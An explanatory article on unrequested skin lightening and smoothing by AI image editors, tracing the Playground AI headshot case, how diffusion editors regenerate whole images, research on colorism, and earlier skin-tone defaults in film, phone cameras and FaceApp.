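# Default beautification in AI image editors: skin tone, colorism and who sets the default

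## What is default beautification, and how can an editor change a face unasked?

An AI image editor takes a photograph and a written instruction, such as "put me on a beach", and returns a changed photograph. Sometimes it also lightens or smooths the person's skin, enlarges their eyes or reduces blemishes. Default beautification refers to these unrequested changes toward a conventional beauty ideal.

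In July 2023, in an early case that drew wide attention, Rona Wang, a 24-year-old Asian American who had studied at MIT, uploaded a selfie to Playground AI. Business Insider reported her prompt as: "Give the girl from the original photo a professional linkedin profile photo." The result closely resembled the selfie but gave her lighter skin and blue eyes, which Wang told Boston.com were "features that made me look Caucasian" (*An MIT student asked AI to make her headshot more ‘professional.’*, 2023). Inquirer Technology's *AI photo editor turns Asian MIT student white* (2023) also mentions dimples and thinner lips. In Michigan Public's *Young professionals are turning to AI to create headshots* (2023), Wang described the skin as "kind of paler", with the yellow undertones gone.

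Suhail Doshi, Playground AI's founder, replied to her within two hours that the models "aren't instructable like that" and would "pick any generic thing based on the prompt". When Boston.com later sent him questions, he responded by asking whether, if he rolled a die once and got a 1, he should conclude that the die was biased toward 1.

Doshi had a point about the die, since one picture cannot show how often a tool lightens skin. *Incident 593*, the entry for this case in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, attributes the result to racial bias in the training data, which is more than the evidence supports. Wang was more careful. She thought the result might be a blip, or that the tool had learned from photos in which most of the "professional" people were white. But Doshi conceded more in his first reply than he took back in his second. If the instruction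 doesn't mention skin and the tool fills the gap with something generic, the generic face still has a skin tone, and it is fair to ask which one.

### What counts as beautification, and as unasked

In *Localize, Don't Beautify*, Sukhrobbek Ilyosbekov (2026) tested whether commercial editors could preview cosmetic surgery on computer-generated faces. The prompts asked only for a change to the jaw and neck or to the nose, but Ilyosbekov reports that the editors' main failure was "generic beautification": smoother skin, brighter teeth and slightly larger eyes.

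The changes in that list fall into four kinds, and an editor could make any one of them without the others. Tone is the lightness and hue of the skin, and it is the change that bears on colorism, the unequal treatment of people by how light or dark they are. (Whiter teeth and bluer eyes are colour changes too, though not of skin.) Texture is the fine surface of the skin, such as pores, wrinkles and stubble. Shape is the geometry of the face, and changes to it include a slimmer jaw, a narrower nose or bigger eyes. Removal of marks means that a particular mole, scar or patch of freckles disappears. This is different from smoothing, though it can look similar, because a face can lose a scar and keep its pores. Friends would often recognise a person by a scar.

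Not every unrequested change is beautification. *Rethinking Where to Edit* (He et al., 2026) shows two failures of Qwen-Image-Edit, an editor from the Chinese company Alibaba. In one, the model altered the tone of a person's portrait while making an unrelated edit, which the paper labels "human beautification". In the other, it moved an elephant without being asked. Wang's thinner lips are harder to classify. Thin lips are hardly a beauty ideal at present, so the change fits better with her own description, that the tool had made her look white.

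The other half of the definition concerns the instruction, which can leave out a person's looks ("remove the flower from his hand"), be vague about them, or explicitly ask for a change ("lighten my skin"). Wang's instruction was vague because "professional" relates to appearance but does not mention skin.

Beautifying a face on request is an ordinary task for an image editor. *Instruction-based Image Editing* (Zang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, lists "portrait enhancement" among the basic editing tasks and gives skin refinement and makeup as examples. *ScaleEdit-12M* (2026), a project that produces training data for editors, has a grading rubric just for "beautification edits". An editor that lightens skin after an explicit request has done what it was asked, so the result shows nothing about its default. Only instructions that don't mention looks, or mention them vaguely,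 can reveal a default.

Instructions that don't mention appearance give clearer evidence of unrequested changes than vague ones, because the maker of the tool can say that a vague instruction asked for the change. Black Forest Labs, which makes the FLUX family of image models, makes a version of this argument in its documentation. In its example, "Transform the person into a Viking" replaced a man's facial features, hair and expression, while an instruction to change only his clothes left his face alone. The company explains that "transform", without a qualifier, often leads the model to make a complete change. That may be right, and it is reasonable to tell users about it, but a vague instruction still shows what an editor associates with a word. If "professional" regularly produced lighter skin, that would be a fact about the editor, even for users who were happy to have some retouching.

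The instructions a study uses therefore limit what it can find. In *Toward Trustworthy Portrait Editing*, Seo, Hong and colleagues (2026) wrote twenty prompts that never ask for a change of race, skin tone or gender, so that they could treat any such shift as unintended. They handled apparent age separately because a few prompts do ask for an older face. Most of the twenty are still vague in the sense used here. One asks the editor to show the person as a cleaner or janitor with a "practical, work-ready appearance", and it is hard to claim that this request has no bearing on looks.

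### How an editor makes the new picture

An editor would not change a face unasked if it altered only the pixels the user selected. Older software manipulates pixel values directly, under the user's control, according to *FLUX.1 Kontext* (Batifol, Diagne and colleagues, 2025). A healing brush used on a cheek, for example, changes only the pixels under the brush. Most instruction-guided editors work quite differently. FLUX.1 Kontext is a useful example because Black Forest Labs has described it in some detail.

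The editor first compresses the photo with an autoencoder, a pair of neural networks that learn to shrink a picture into a much smaller grid of numbers and to rebuild the picture from that grid. The editor then cuts the grid into small blocks called tokens, and it turns the written instruction into tokens as well.

To generate the new picture, the editor then sets up a second grid and fills it with random noise. A large network takes in the instruction, the code of the original photo and the noisy grid together, and estimates which way each number in the noisy grid should move to come closer to a finished picture. The program moves the numbers a little that way and runs the network again. The basic method takes 50 to 250 runs of the network, but commercial versions use shortcuts that need far fewer.

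Finally, the second half of the autoencoder decodes the finished grid into pixels.

In the middle step, the code of the original photo stays fixed as a reference, while the network generates the picture that the user receives entirely from the noisy grid. So even if the instruction was about a hat, the network also generates a new forehead, using the old one as a guide. Chen, Zeng and colleagues (2025) point out in *RegionE* that Step1X-Edit, FLUX.1 Kontext and Qwen-Image-Edit all apply "a uniform generation process across the entire image", with as much computation for the parts that should stay the same as for the part that should change. They regard this mainly as a waste of computing time, and they made the three models two to two and a half times as fast by treating the unedited areas separately.

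Other editors are autoregressive models, which generate an image piece by piece and condition each piece on the ones before it. They too have to generate every piece, including the ones nobody wanted to change.

Compression alone changes a picture. Batifol and colleagues passed 4,096 test pictures through several autoencoders without editing them and compared the outputs with the originals. The typical error works out to about 7 steps on the 0-to-255 pixel scale for Kontext's autoencoder and about 14 for an older one from the Stable Diffusion family. Pores and fine lines are probably among the first details lost. Some loss of skin texture may therefore have nothing to do with beauty, though it is harder to see why such an error would lighten skin rather than darken it.

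### Why "keep everything else the same" is a skill

Since the network generates the whole picture anew, it has to reproduce the parts that should not change, and it can do this only as well as it has learned to. Its lessons are before-and-after examples: a source photo, an instruction and the correct edited picture. Black Forest Labs collected millions of them for Kontext. In training, the developers take the code $x$ of the correct picture, mix it with noise $\varepsilon$ in some proportion $t$, so that

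$$z_t = (1-t)\,x + t\,\varepsilon,$$

and have the network $v_\theta$ estimate the direction from picture to noise, given the mixture, the source photo $y$ and the instruction $c$. The error that training reduces is

$$\lVert v_\theta(z_t, t, y, c) - (\varepsilon - x) \rVert^2.$$

This formula covers the whole picture at once, with no separate term for faces or for the area outside the edit. The network learns to leave a face alone because the faces in the "before" and "after" pictures match in the training examples. If the "after" faces were on average a little smoother, slight smoothing would be the correct output under this formula.

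Much therefore depends on the examples, which other AI models often made. *VeloEdit* (2026) describes how the developers of InstructPix2Pix, a pioneering editor, built a large training set automatically with a language model and an image generator. Developers filter such data, and Zang and colleagues describe checks that compare the original with the edited picture and discard pairs whose unedited areas differ too much. Such checks catch large changes, such as a missing wall, more easily than small ones, such as a slightly paler cheek.

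He and colleagues trace unrequested changes to the lack of any built-in limit on where an edit may happen, which leaves every part of the picture "equally mutable". *SR-Edit* (2026) likewise warns that a successful edit can still cause unintended changes elsewhere in the picture, including "identity degradation". This convincingly explains how a face can change unasked, but not why the changes should lean toward lighter or smoother skin, because errors with no built-in bias would go in every direction.

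One small test suggests that an editor can learn to avoid this drift and leave the rest of a face almost unchanged. Ilyosbekov scored each edit from 0 to 1 by how much of the measured colour change fell inside the requested region. Every prompt also told the editor to keep skin tone, colour and lighting identical. When asked for a facelift-style change to the jaw and neck of eight synthetic faces, four of the five commercial editors had median scores between 0.54 and 0.62, where 0.5 means that the upper face changed as much as the jaw. The fifth, FLUX 3, scored 1, but only because it returned near-copies of the photos. On nose edits, however, FLUX 3 clearly changed the nose and still scored 0.99. The nose test covered only seven noses, and the score does not record the direction of a change, so it cannot distinguish beautification from blur.

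The makers do not promise that the rest of an image will stay the same. OpenAI's *GPT-Image-2.6 prompting guide* advises users to write "change only X" and then list what must stay. Its sample prompt for changing a woman's clothes includes an instruction not to change her face, skin tone or body shape. If an area must stay identical pixel for pixel, the guide recommends pasting the finished edit back into the original photo.

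### Open-weight models and closed services

Finding out what an editor does by default requires running it many times, and how much can be learned depends on how the maker distributes it. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the trained network, so anyone with suitable hardware can run it. With a closed commercial service, the network stays on the company's servers, and outsiders can only submit a photo and an instruction and see the result.

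Seo and colleagues ran three open-weight editors with fixed settings, including the seed, the number that determines the random noise from which a picture starts. Another researcher can repeat such a test exactly, or change one word of the prompt and nothing else. Researchers cannot tell from the weights which pictures the developer trained the model on.

Closed services allow much less. Of the five that Ilyosbekov tested, only Google's Nano Banana 2.1 accepted a seed, and the gateway he used did not offer fixed versions of every model. He recorded the date of each run because he considers the services "moving targets". An auditor can run a closed service as often as the budget allows, but cannot be sure that the model behind it is the same from one week to the next.

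The company also chooses default settings that most users will never see. Some of OpenAI's earlier image models have a setting for how hard the model tries to match the facial features in the input photo, which defaults to low. GPT-Image-2.6 has a "complexity" setting for how much the model plans before it draws. It defaults to high, though OpenAI warns that higher complexity can "introduce unwanted changes".

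## What is colorism, and why would a lightened photo do harm?

Of all the changes an editor can make to a face unasked, changing the skin tone matters most socially. Smoothing the skin may please or annoy the person in the photo, but lightening it also affects how others see them, because people in many countries judge beauty and class by skin tone.

The novelist Alice Walker is usually credited with coining the word "colorism", which appears in her 1983 essay collection *In Search of Our Mothers' Gardens*. The sociologist Margaret Hunter's *The Persistent Problem of Colorism* (2007) defines it as discrimination that privileges light-skinned people of colour over dark-skinned ones. Hunter distinguishes it from racism, which exposes African Americans of any shade to some discrimination because of their race. Colorism depends on skin tone, and affects how often and how harshly a person faces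 discrimination. A light-skinned Mexican American may still experience racism, while a dark-skinned one may experience both.

People can also practise colorism within their own group. In 2002 the US agency that enforces job discrimination law sued the owners of a Mexican restaurant in San Antonio, after a white manager said they had told him to hire only light-skinned staff for the dining room. The agency won, and the restaurant paid $100,000.

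Ellis Monk (2021), in *The Unceasing Significance of Colorism*, uses a common definition of colorism that covers a preference for straight hair and European-looking features as well as lighter skin. Under that definition, the thinner lips in Rona Wang's headshot count as much as the paler skin. Dixon and Telles (2017), in *Skin Color and Colorism*, a review of research worldwide, doubt that colour can be separated from race everywhere. In the United States, race traditionally followed descent. Under the "one-drop rule" a single African ancestor made a person Black, so shade could matter only among people already classed as Black. In much of Latin America, people classify one another by appearance, and the Brazilian census asked "what is your color" for more than a century before it added "or race" in 1991. The same lightened photo might therefore be seen as colorism in the United States and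 as racism in Brazil.

### What lighter skin is worth

Most of the numbers come from the United States, and the gaps are large. Among Americans aged 25 to 44, Monk puts the schooling gap between white and Black people at 10.2 months, and the gap between the lightest- and darkest-skinned Black people at 15.4 months. He concludes that there is as much educational inequality by shade among Black Americans as between Black and white Americans. The comparison is a little unfair, since the first gap is between two averages while the second is between two extremes, and the figures come from different surveys. In the National Longitudinal Survey of Youth, which has followed a group of young Americans since 1997, the gaps by shade among Black respondents are smaller than the overall gap between Black and white respondents.

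Goldsmith, Hamilton and Darity (2007), in *From Dark to Light*, tested a theory they call "preference for whiteness". It predicts that the darker a Black worker's skin, the further their pay falls behind that of white workers and lighter Black workers. Data from two surveys that recorded skin shade largely fitted the prediction. They then broke the wage gaps into components and found that favourable treatment of lighter-skinned workers was a major source of them. Monk cites economists' estimates that Black workers with medium skin earned 26.5% less than white workers and those with dark skin 34.5% less, while the gap for light-skinned Black workers was small and statistically insignificant.

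Not every dataset shows such a clear gradient. Hersch's *Skin-Tone Effects among African Americans* used three sources and found that lighter skin went consistently with more schooling but less consistently with higher wages. *Looking through the Shades* (Rosenblum, Darity and colleagues, 2015) found a wage penalty for darker skin among immigrants to the United States, but only among Latin Americans. *Colorism and immigrant earnings in the United States, 2015–2024* (2024) reports a substantial penalty for immigrants from countries where people have darker skin. But it matches workers to skin-colour data by country, which makes it hard to separate the effect of skin colour from other effects of the country they left.

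It is harder to say what causes the gaps. In *Pathways to Skin Color Stratification*, Abascal and Garcia (2022) point out that scholars use "colorism" both for the inequality and for the unequal treatment that might produce it, and that the inequality could exist today without the treatment. They explain that light-skinned Black and Latino families had ancestors who faced less discrimination, or who were white, and who passed on more money and education. A lighter-skinned person may therefore earn more because of a better start in life, even if no employer considers skin tone.

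Abascal and Garcia tested this on Black and Latino respondents in the youth survey, which had unusually detailed information on parents, including their wealth. Family background accounted for 29 to 44% of the association between skin colour and employment, earnings and occupational prestige. They then compared siblings, who share a family history but can differ in shade. The darker sibling still tended to do worse, but the differences were not statistically significant. Abascal and Garcia rightly warn against reading this as proof that discrimination no longer matters, because sibling comparisons rely only on families whose children differ in shade, which makes the estimates imprecise.

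In *Colorism Revisited*, Bucca (2024) used two surveys to estimate how strong an unmeasured difference between people would have to be to explain the gaps away. Evidence of a present-day effect of skin colour held up only for college degrees among white Americans and family income among Hispanic Americans. For Black Americans, he found signs of a general penalty for being Black that varied little by shade. This is hard to reconcile with Goldsmith and colleagues' interpretation. The disagreement is mainly about how much of a gap researchers can attribute to discrimination after controlling for the differences they measured.

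The dispute matters for photographs because lightening a headshot does not change what the person inherited. The lighter version can affect the person's prospects only if viewers react to skin tone itself.

There is good evidence that people are sometimes treated worse for having darker skin or looking more stereotypically Black. Monk describes a study of court cases by the psychologist Jennifer Eberhardt and colleagues, which found that defendants who looked more stereotypically Black were more likely to receive a death sentence, with other relevant factors held constant. Marriage is an even more direct case because families choose openly. In the Indian state of West Bengal, economists interviewed 783 families who had placed matrimonial advertisements in the main Bengali newspaper, *Anandabazar Patrika*, between October 2002 and March 2003, and recorded which replies each family meant to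 pursue. Families looking for a bride meant to pursue about 28% of the letters. Each step darker in the woman's stated skin tone lowered her chance by about five percentage points, after allowing for her education, caste, age and height.

When families were choosing a spouse, a very light-skinned woman with no education stood a better chance than a dark-skinned woman with a college degree. Caste mattered more than colour. A woman of the same caste gained about 17 points, roughly as much as she would from skin three shades lighter. The families were mostly well-educated and upper-middle-class, so the numbers may not hold for India as a whole. But these were choices about real spouses, which are better evidence than a survey of opinions, and a photograph lightened by one or two shades could plausibly change such a choice.

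Health studies suggest that how people see their own skin matters as well. In *The Cost of Color*, Monk found that health differences by skin tone among Black Americans often rivalled or exceeded the difference between Black and white Americans. The shade people reported for themselves was a better predictor of the discrimination they perceived than the shade an interviewer gave them. In *How Skin Tone Influences Relationships Between Discrimination and Mental Health*, Hamler (2023) studied 837 African Americans aged 55 and over and found that discrimination was more strongly associated with worse mental health among those with darker skin. The findings in both studies are correlations. Dixon and Telles mention a study in which blood pressure was associated with people's own ratings of their skin colour but not with instrument measurements of it. That could mean that social experience matters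 more than pigment, or that ill health changes how people rate their skin.

Social status can also affect how people perceive skin tone. Researchers who study Latin America call one version of this "money whitening", in which people see someone as lighter after that person rises socially. Abascal and Garcia describe an earlier experiment of their own in which observers rated the same face as darker when it came with a distinctively Latino name. An editor that lightened a face whenever the user asked for a "professional" photo would be making a similar change to the image itself.

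### Where the preference came from

Scholars of the Americas usually trace colorism to European colonisation and slavery. Slaveholders in the American South gave more of the indoor work to lighter-skinned slaves, many of whom were the children of enslaved women raped by white owners. This work gave them a better chance to learn to read, learn a trade or gain their freedom. The advantage outlasted slavery because families passed it on. Abascal and Garcia cite census records from 1860 to 1880 in which households with two "mulatto" partners (the census term for people of mixed ancestry) held 30 to 90% more wealth than households with at least one Black partner. Elite Black clubs later used "paper bag tests" to keep out people whose skin was darker than a brown paper bag, and according to Monk the tests continued at balls well into the 1970s.

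Spanish and Portuguese colonisers also ranked people by ancestry and colour, with Europeans on top. In the late nineteenth century, many Latin American governments encouraged European immigration to "whiten" their populations.

European colonialism does not explain colorism everywhere, because light skin already carried prestige in places that Europeans had not colonised. In Japan, according to Dixon and Telles, whiteness has stood for class privilege, spiritual purity and feminine beauty for centuries, perhaps for more than a millennium. The usual explanation in Asia is that poor people worked in the sun and rich people stayed indoors, so a pale face was a sign of leisure. Around the Indian Ocean and in North Africa, the Arab slave trade had spread ideas of dark-skinned inferiority by the tenth century.

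India is the most contested case. Some scholars trace the link between skin colour and caste to the ancient Hindu texts that set out the caste hierarchy. Others reply that the caste groups' symbolic colours did not run from light to dark, and that some gods and some high-caste people had dark skin. They think light skin became a mark of caste later, because upper-class people could avoid outdoor labour, and that British rule then strengthened the association.

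Both accounts are probably right, to different degrees in different places. The Japanese evidence shows that the preference for light skin did not always come from colonial rule. But Dixon and Telles add that the early preferences often lacked the racial ranking that came with colonialism, and that the two have increasingly merged into one global preference. The Philippines went through Spanish and then American colonial rankings, and more recently absorbed beauty ideals from Japan, Korea and China. The historical evidence about sub-Saharan Africa before colonial rule is thin.

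A preference for pale skin can still do harm when it has an older local origin. If pale skin signals that a woman has never had to work in a field, preferring it ranks her above the women who do.

### Whiteness or a local light-skin ideal?

Someone who defends a lightening default in East or South Asia might say that people there simply like light skin and aren't trying to look European. There is some truth in this. Japanese artists often painted Japanese people as whiter than Europeans, whom they sometimes showed as grey or flesh-coloured. A light tan has signalled leisure to white Americans since the 1920s, but tanning has not caught on in the same way in China, where a comparison of fashion magazines found an overwhelming preference for very fair models. Most people who use skin-lightening products also deny that they want to pass for white, and say they want to be a lighter, improved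 version of themselves.

Hunter doubts that the improved version is all that local. Dixon and Telles quote her describing a "new global beauty" that looks multicultural but is "old-fashioned, white beauty repackaged with dark hair". Cosmetic surgery on eyelids and noses gives her view some support, because the association of pale skin with an indoor life would not explain a preference for a different nose.

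*Do All Asians Look the Same?* (You, Park and colleagues, 2023) tried to measure the ideal skin tone. The team collected about 18,000 Instagram selfies under hashtags they took to be Korean, Japanese, Thai and Hong Kong Chinese, sampled the cheek colour and reduced each group to 20 main colours. They wanted edited selfies because they assumed that people retouch photos to look the way they would like to look. The colours extended to lighter and cooler (pinker) shades than those in Pantone's skin-tone guide and L'Oréal's colour chart, two cosmetics industry standards, and the Japanese selfies were the coolest.

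This is weak evidence for a light-skin ideal. The team discarded every colour with a lightness below 60 on a scale of 0 to 100, assuming that anything darker was a shadow or a filter, so darker skin could hardly have appeared in the results. They had no unedited photos of the same people for comparison. The hashtag for Thailand, *cantik*, is a Malay and Indonesian word, so those faces may not have been Thai. The differences between countries were also small. On the team's measure of distance, the Chinese and Korean colours lay 0.551 apart, and the Japanese colours lay 0.565 to 0.580 from the others. The study does little more than give some reason to doubt that there is a single "Asian" preference.

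The scholarship on Japan and Korea that You and colleagues cite is more useful. The anthropologist Mikiko Ashikari connects pale make-up in Japan with ideas of middle-class womanhood and Japanese identity, and notes that people there have associated tanned skin with minorities such as Okinawans and Koreans. So the ideal of pale skin can be entirely local and still be used to look down on people.

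In Korea, K-pop fans often edit pictures of the singers to make their skin bright and flawless, in line with a Korean style of skin whitening called *mibaek*. Some foreign fans accused these editors of whitewashing and recoloured the pictures to restore the "natural" tone. Other fans, Koreans among them, objected that the recoloured versions had a yellow tint that reflected Western ideas about Asians more than the singers' faces. Neither side had a neutral picture to compare against. Makers of image editors would be unwise to infer a person's "real" skin colour from their ethnicity, whether they mean to lighten the skin or to keep it from being lightened.

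In the research that Dixon and Telles review, the association between light skin and attractiveness is stronger for women than for men in Western countries. In one American study, interest in women rose steadily as their skin got lighter, while the darkest men ranked second in attractiveness. Rondilla and Spickard, who study Asian Americans, asked people to tell stories about pictures of three women with different skin colours. Respondents praised light skin in general, but chose the woman with the medium skin colour as the preferred wife and daughter-in-law.

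### Skin-lightening products and their dangers

This widespread preference supports a multibillion-dollar industry. The sociologist Evelyn Nakano Glenn wrote a chapter on the global trade in skin whitening for the essay collection *Shades of Difference*. Dixon and Telles reproduce World Health Organization figures from 2011, according to which 77% of women in Nigeria, 59% in Togo and 35% in South Africa regularly used skin-lightening products. In China, Malaysia, the Philippines and South Korea the share was about 40%. These figures are fifteen years old, and the 77% figure for Nigeria probably depends a good deal on which women the surveyors asked. Even if the true shares were half as large, using these products would still be common in all these countries. The typical users are young, urban and educated.

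Some skin-lightening products are dangerous. Mercury salts lighten the skin by blocking the production of melanin, its main pigment, but the skin also absorbs the mercury. The World Health Organization warns that this can damage the kidneys, and lists rashes, scarring, anxiety and depression among the other effects. Hydroquinone also suppresses melanin. Doctors prescribe it for dark patches, but long unsupervised use can cause ochronosis, a blue-black discolouration that is very hard to reverse. Many other lightening creams contain neither substance, and the danger depends heavily on the ingredients.

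Scholars disagree about why people take the risk. Ronald Hall calls the desire for lighter skin a "bleaching syndrome", an ideal that colonised people have internalised to their own harm. Hunter thinks buyers are often rational. If lighter skin brings better jobs and marriages, it is a kind of capital, and people buy creams to try to acquire it. Her view fits the marriage letters from West Bengal better than Hall's does. It also implies that telling people to love their skin will achieve little while others still reward lighter skin.

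### What a lightened photo could do

Any harm from a lightened photo has to come through what the picture leads people to believe or do, because the edit itself doesn't expose anyone to mercury, as some skin-lightening creams do, or lower anyone's wages. Harm could occur in four main ways, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

The most certain harm is misrepresentation. A woman who asks for a new background and gets back a lighter face has an inaccurate picture of herself, whatever she or anyone else feels about it. How much this matters depends on how the picture is used. On a dating site or a job application, it might even help her, given the research Monk cites in which people judge darker faces as less competent and less attractive. But she did not ask for that benefit, and it would depend on a prejudice that works against her as soon as people meet her in person.

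The lighter picture could also make her own people doubt that she belongs. Hunter describes how light-skinned members of ethnic minorities often have to prove that they belong, and *Beyond a Single Story*, on colorism among Black college students, describes the accusation of being "not Black enough". Friends who see a lightened portrait may well assume that she chose the shade, as foreign K-pop fans assumed Korean editors had. Applying this to ordinary users is an inference, though a modest one.

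The user may also take the lighter version as a judgment on their real skin. People usually expect a photo tool to improve a picture, so an unrequested change can look like a correction. In one Dutch experiment, teenage girls who looked at retouched selfies of other girls were less satisfied with their own bodies afterward than girls who saw the originals, and the effect was strongest among those who tended to compare themselves with others. But those pictures showed strangers, and the retouching changed their bodies and smoothed their skin, so such experiments do not settle how people react to their own face made two shades lighter. The effect might be worse because the comparison is so exact, or the user might shrug and blame the software, as Wang more or less did.

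In the 1970s, Anderson and Cromwell asked Black American adolescents about skin colour. In 80.2% of the answers, the adolescents agreed that most Black people felt Black was beautiful. Yet they also associated light brown skin with the smartest boy and the prettiest skin, and dark brown skin with the ugliest. People can hold both attitudes at once, so someone who sincerely says they like their colour may still be hurt when an image editor lightens it as if that were an improvement.

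A third possible harm is that a whole group's idea of what its members normally look like could shift. Film and television already skew this idea. Hunter observes that nearly all the actors in Latin American *telenovelas* look white, except for those who play the maids. Snapshots of cousins and neighbours help correct this impression, but would do so less if an editor lightened them too. Some evidence suggests that such norms can change. In 1947, Kenneth and Mamie Clark found that Black American children tended to prefer white dolls to black ones. When other researchers repeated the test in the late 1960s, after the civil rights movement, Black children preferred the black dolls. If the change was real, a political movement produced it over two decades, which is weak support for the claim that an image editor could push preferences the other way. You and colleagues believe that beauty apps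 shape the preferences they were built to satisfy, but a single collection of selfies cannot show this. The case for this harm rests on scale, because a slight lightening that would be trivial in one portrait could matter if it were the same in hundreds of millions.

The last possible harm is that lightened photos increase demand for skin-lightening products. They resemble the products' advertisements, which promise customers a lighter version of their own face. If Hunter is right that people buy the creams because they believe lighter skin brings advantages, an edited photo would increase demand only if it strengthened that belief or made a lighter self seem attainable. For the photo to lead to kidney damage, the user would have to become dissatisfied with their skin tone, buy a product as a result, and happen to choose one that contains mercury. Each step is plausible, but the chain as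 a whole is a guess. This is the weakest of the four arguments against a lightening default, though it involves the gravest injury.

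## How did film, phone cameras and beauty filters treat skin tone?

Colour film had a built-in standard for skin in the 1950s, and phones and selfie apps had their own before AI image editors did. Companies have changed several of these standards, sometimes within days of a complaint and sometimes after decades.

### Colour film and the Shirley card

In the early 1950s Kodak sold almost all the colour film used in the United States and also printed the pictures. After the federal government moved against this monopoly in 1954, Kodak agreed to let other companies do the printing. According to KALW's *How Kodak's Shirley Cards Set Photography's Skin-Tone Standard* (2014), an NPR radio report, Kodak kept the colours consistent by sending each independent lab a finished portrait of a studio model, Shirley Page, and a negative to process. The lab made its own print from the negative and compared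 it with Kodak's to check the printer's settings. Technicians assumed that if Shirley looked right, everyone else would too.

Later models were also called "Shirley". In the early decades all the models were white, and the cards often carried the word "normal".

The cards affected only the printing. Lorna Roth, a media scholar at Concordia University in Montreal who interviewed Kodak staff, explains in ZUM's *A Matter of Skin* (2016) that the film also favoured light skin. Its dynamic range, the span from the lightest to the darkest tone it could record in one picture, was too narrow for school photographs in Rochester, New York, in the 1950s. Dark-skinned children's faces lost their contours, while light-skinned children in the same picture came out overexposed.

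Photographers got much better pictures when they photographed the children one at a time, because they could adjust for each child. So the film could record dark skin, but only with extra effort. Roth quotes the photographer Syreeta McFadden, who said this effort involved more expensive lenses, faster professional film and, on the bad advice of white instructors, Vaseline on the skin.

Film usually made dark faces look muddy, ashen or nearly black, whereas the tool that edited Rona Wang's headshot lightened it. The history of film is therefore good evidence that a photographic technology can suit some skin tones better than others, but not that such technologies generally lighten people.

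Accounts of why Kodak improved its film differ. Kodak executives told Roth that the push came from large commercial customers in the mid-1960s and 1970s. A chocolate company complained that its advertisements did not show the difference between dark, bittersweet and milk chocolate, and furniture makers complained about wood grain. Kodak staff had already discussed parents' complaints about school photographs but had not changed the film. Jim Lyon, who joined Kodak in the 1970s, told NPR that he began using Black models heavily in tests because he wanted a film that reproduced everyone's skin properly, and that the practice caught on quickly.

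Both accounts may be true, since a film improved for chocolate would still need testing on faces. Both rest on the memories of Kodak insiders, and the chocolate story is perhaps more believable because it makes the company look worse. *How Camera Film Captured the Bias in American Culture* (Ramirez, 2020) calls the bias in the film "undetected", which seems too generous if parents were complaining about it.

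In the 1990s Kodak sold a consumer film called Gold Max. In 1997 the manager of Kodak's research lab said it could photograph "the details of a dark horse in low light", which Roth suspects was code for dark-skinned people. In 1996 and 1997 Kodak produced reference cards showing African, Asian and white women, though Roth notes that all three had rather pale complexions. The cards were slow to circulate, probably because labs were used to the old ones.

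### From accurate skin to preferred skin

Television had the same problem. Roth reports that American studios could not find one camera setting that suited both Whoopi Goldberg and the pale-skinned interviewer Barbara Walters. For a while each woman needed her own camera, and the control room merged the two pictures. In the early 1990s a team at the Dutch company Philips built a prototype camera with separate memory settings for darker and lighter skin. The team also added "digital cosmetics" that could modify wrinkles, age lines and blemishes.

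Printing engineers had long asked which skin colours people like to see. In *Preferred Skin Colour Reproduction*, a doctoral thesis supported by the printer maker Hewlett-Packard, Zeng (2011) developed software to adjust photographs to those preferences. The software finds pixels whose colours fall within a range typical of skin, then shifts those colours toward a "preferred skin colour centre", a target Zeng found by asking people to judge photographs with differently adjusted skin.

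A program like this is a simple ancestor of default beautification, since it could change skin in a holiday photo when the owner only wanted a print. Zeng's main finding was that observers preferred skin more saturated than real skin. The target was not pale skin. He gives it in CIELAB, a colour space with one axis for lightness and two others, a* and b*, for hue and saturation. For a mix of skin colours, the preferred centre was at about a* = 21 and b* = 24. These values set the hue and saturation but not the lightness, which he treats separately.

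East Asian observers preferred slightly less saturated skin than African and white observers did, whether they were judging East Asian, African or white faces. *Colour and Tolerance of Preferred Skin Colours* (2010) reports that earlier studies consistently found that preferred skin colours differ from real ones, but disagreed about what the preferred colours were. If a program corrects everyone's skin toward a preferred colour, someone therefore has to choose whose preference it uses.

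### Phones that retouched by default

Phone makers brought retouching to many more people. Many phones came with a "beauty mode" already switched on, according to DIYPhotography's *Google turns off automatic photo enhancements*, which also mentions an iPhone case that Apple called a bug. T3 reported that the camera app on Google's phones also retouched faces by default until the company reversed this in 2020.

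Google announced in *More controls and transparency for your selfies* that face retouching would be off by default on its phones, starting with the Pixel 4a. The company also said that apps should clearly indicate when retouching is active and keep it off once a user has switched it off.

After studies in four countries, Google concluded in *Finding Wellbeing in Filters and Selfies* (2020), a post for designers, that people can take automatic retouching as a sign that their appearance needs adjusting. This implied criticism was among the most common concerns its researchers heard.

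That finding supports the worry that users will take an unrequested change as a judgment on their face. But the numbers in the post are less relevant because they don't compare people whose phones retouched photos by default with people whose phones did not. Google reports that 80% of parents worried about filters and that two-thirds of teenagers said peers had bullied them over how they looked in selfies.

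Google also changed its wording, because it thought words such as "beautification" and "enhancement" imply that something was wrong with the original face. It renamed its feature "face retouching" and replaced the sparkles on the icon with an editing pen. Trusted Reviews contrasted this with Samsung's use of the word "beauty", and noted that Google also renamed its "natural" setting for light retouching "subtle". That was a sensible change, because "natural" suggests that the retouched face is the real one.

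Turning retouching off does not produce a neutral picture, because the camera's software still has to set the exposure and colour balance, which affect how dark a face looks. In 2021 Google introduced Real Tone on the Pixel 6, a set of changes to face detection, exposure and colour balance designed to render darker skin more accurately. Real Tone changed the default rendering of every photo, whereas Google's 2020 decision stopped the camera from adding a cosmetic effect that users had not requested.

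### FaceApp's "hot" filter

FaceApp, a phone app that became very popular in early 2017, used neural networks to make people in selfies smile or look older, and it had a filter called "hot". The app's founder, Yaroslav Goncharov, had told TechCrunch that it could make users "more attractive", according to The Fader's *The CEO Of FaceApp Has Apologized For Its Skin-Whitening “Hot” Filter* (2017). In April, users complained that the filter lightened their skin and altered their features, and some said it made them look more European.

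Goncharov, the head of the company that built the filter, apologised. The Guardian's *FaceApp apologises for 'racist' filter that lightens users' skintone* (2017) quotes him as calling the lightening an "unfortunate side-effect" of the neural network, which he attributed to bias in the training set. The AI Incident Database later gave the same explanation for Wang's headshot. Goncharov was in a position to know the cause, but he published nothing that would let anyone check his explanation.

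FaceApp first renamed the filter "spark". Goncharov told The Independent that this was to remove any positive connotation while the company worked on a complete fix. The new name no longer implied that lighter skin is more attractive, but the change did not affect the pictures the filter produced.

In August FaceApp released filters that changed a user's apparent ethnicity. After heavy criticism, Goncharov promised to remove them within hours, Fortune (2017) reported. The company could delete these filters because they were separate features, but a learned association between attractiveness and pale skin was harder to remove.

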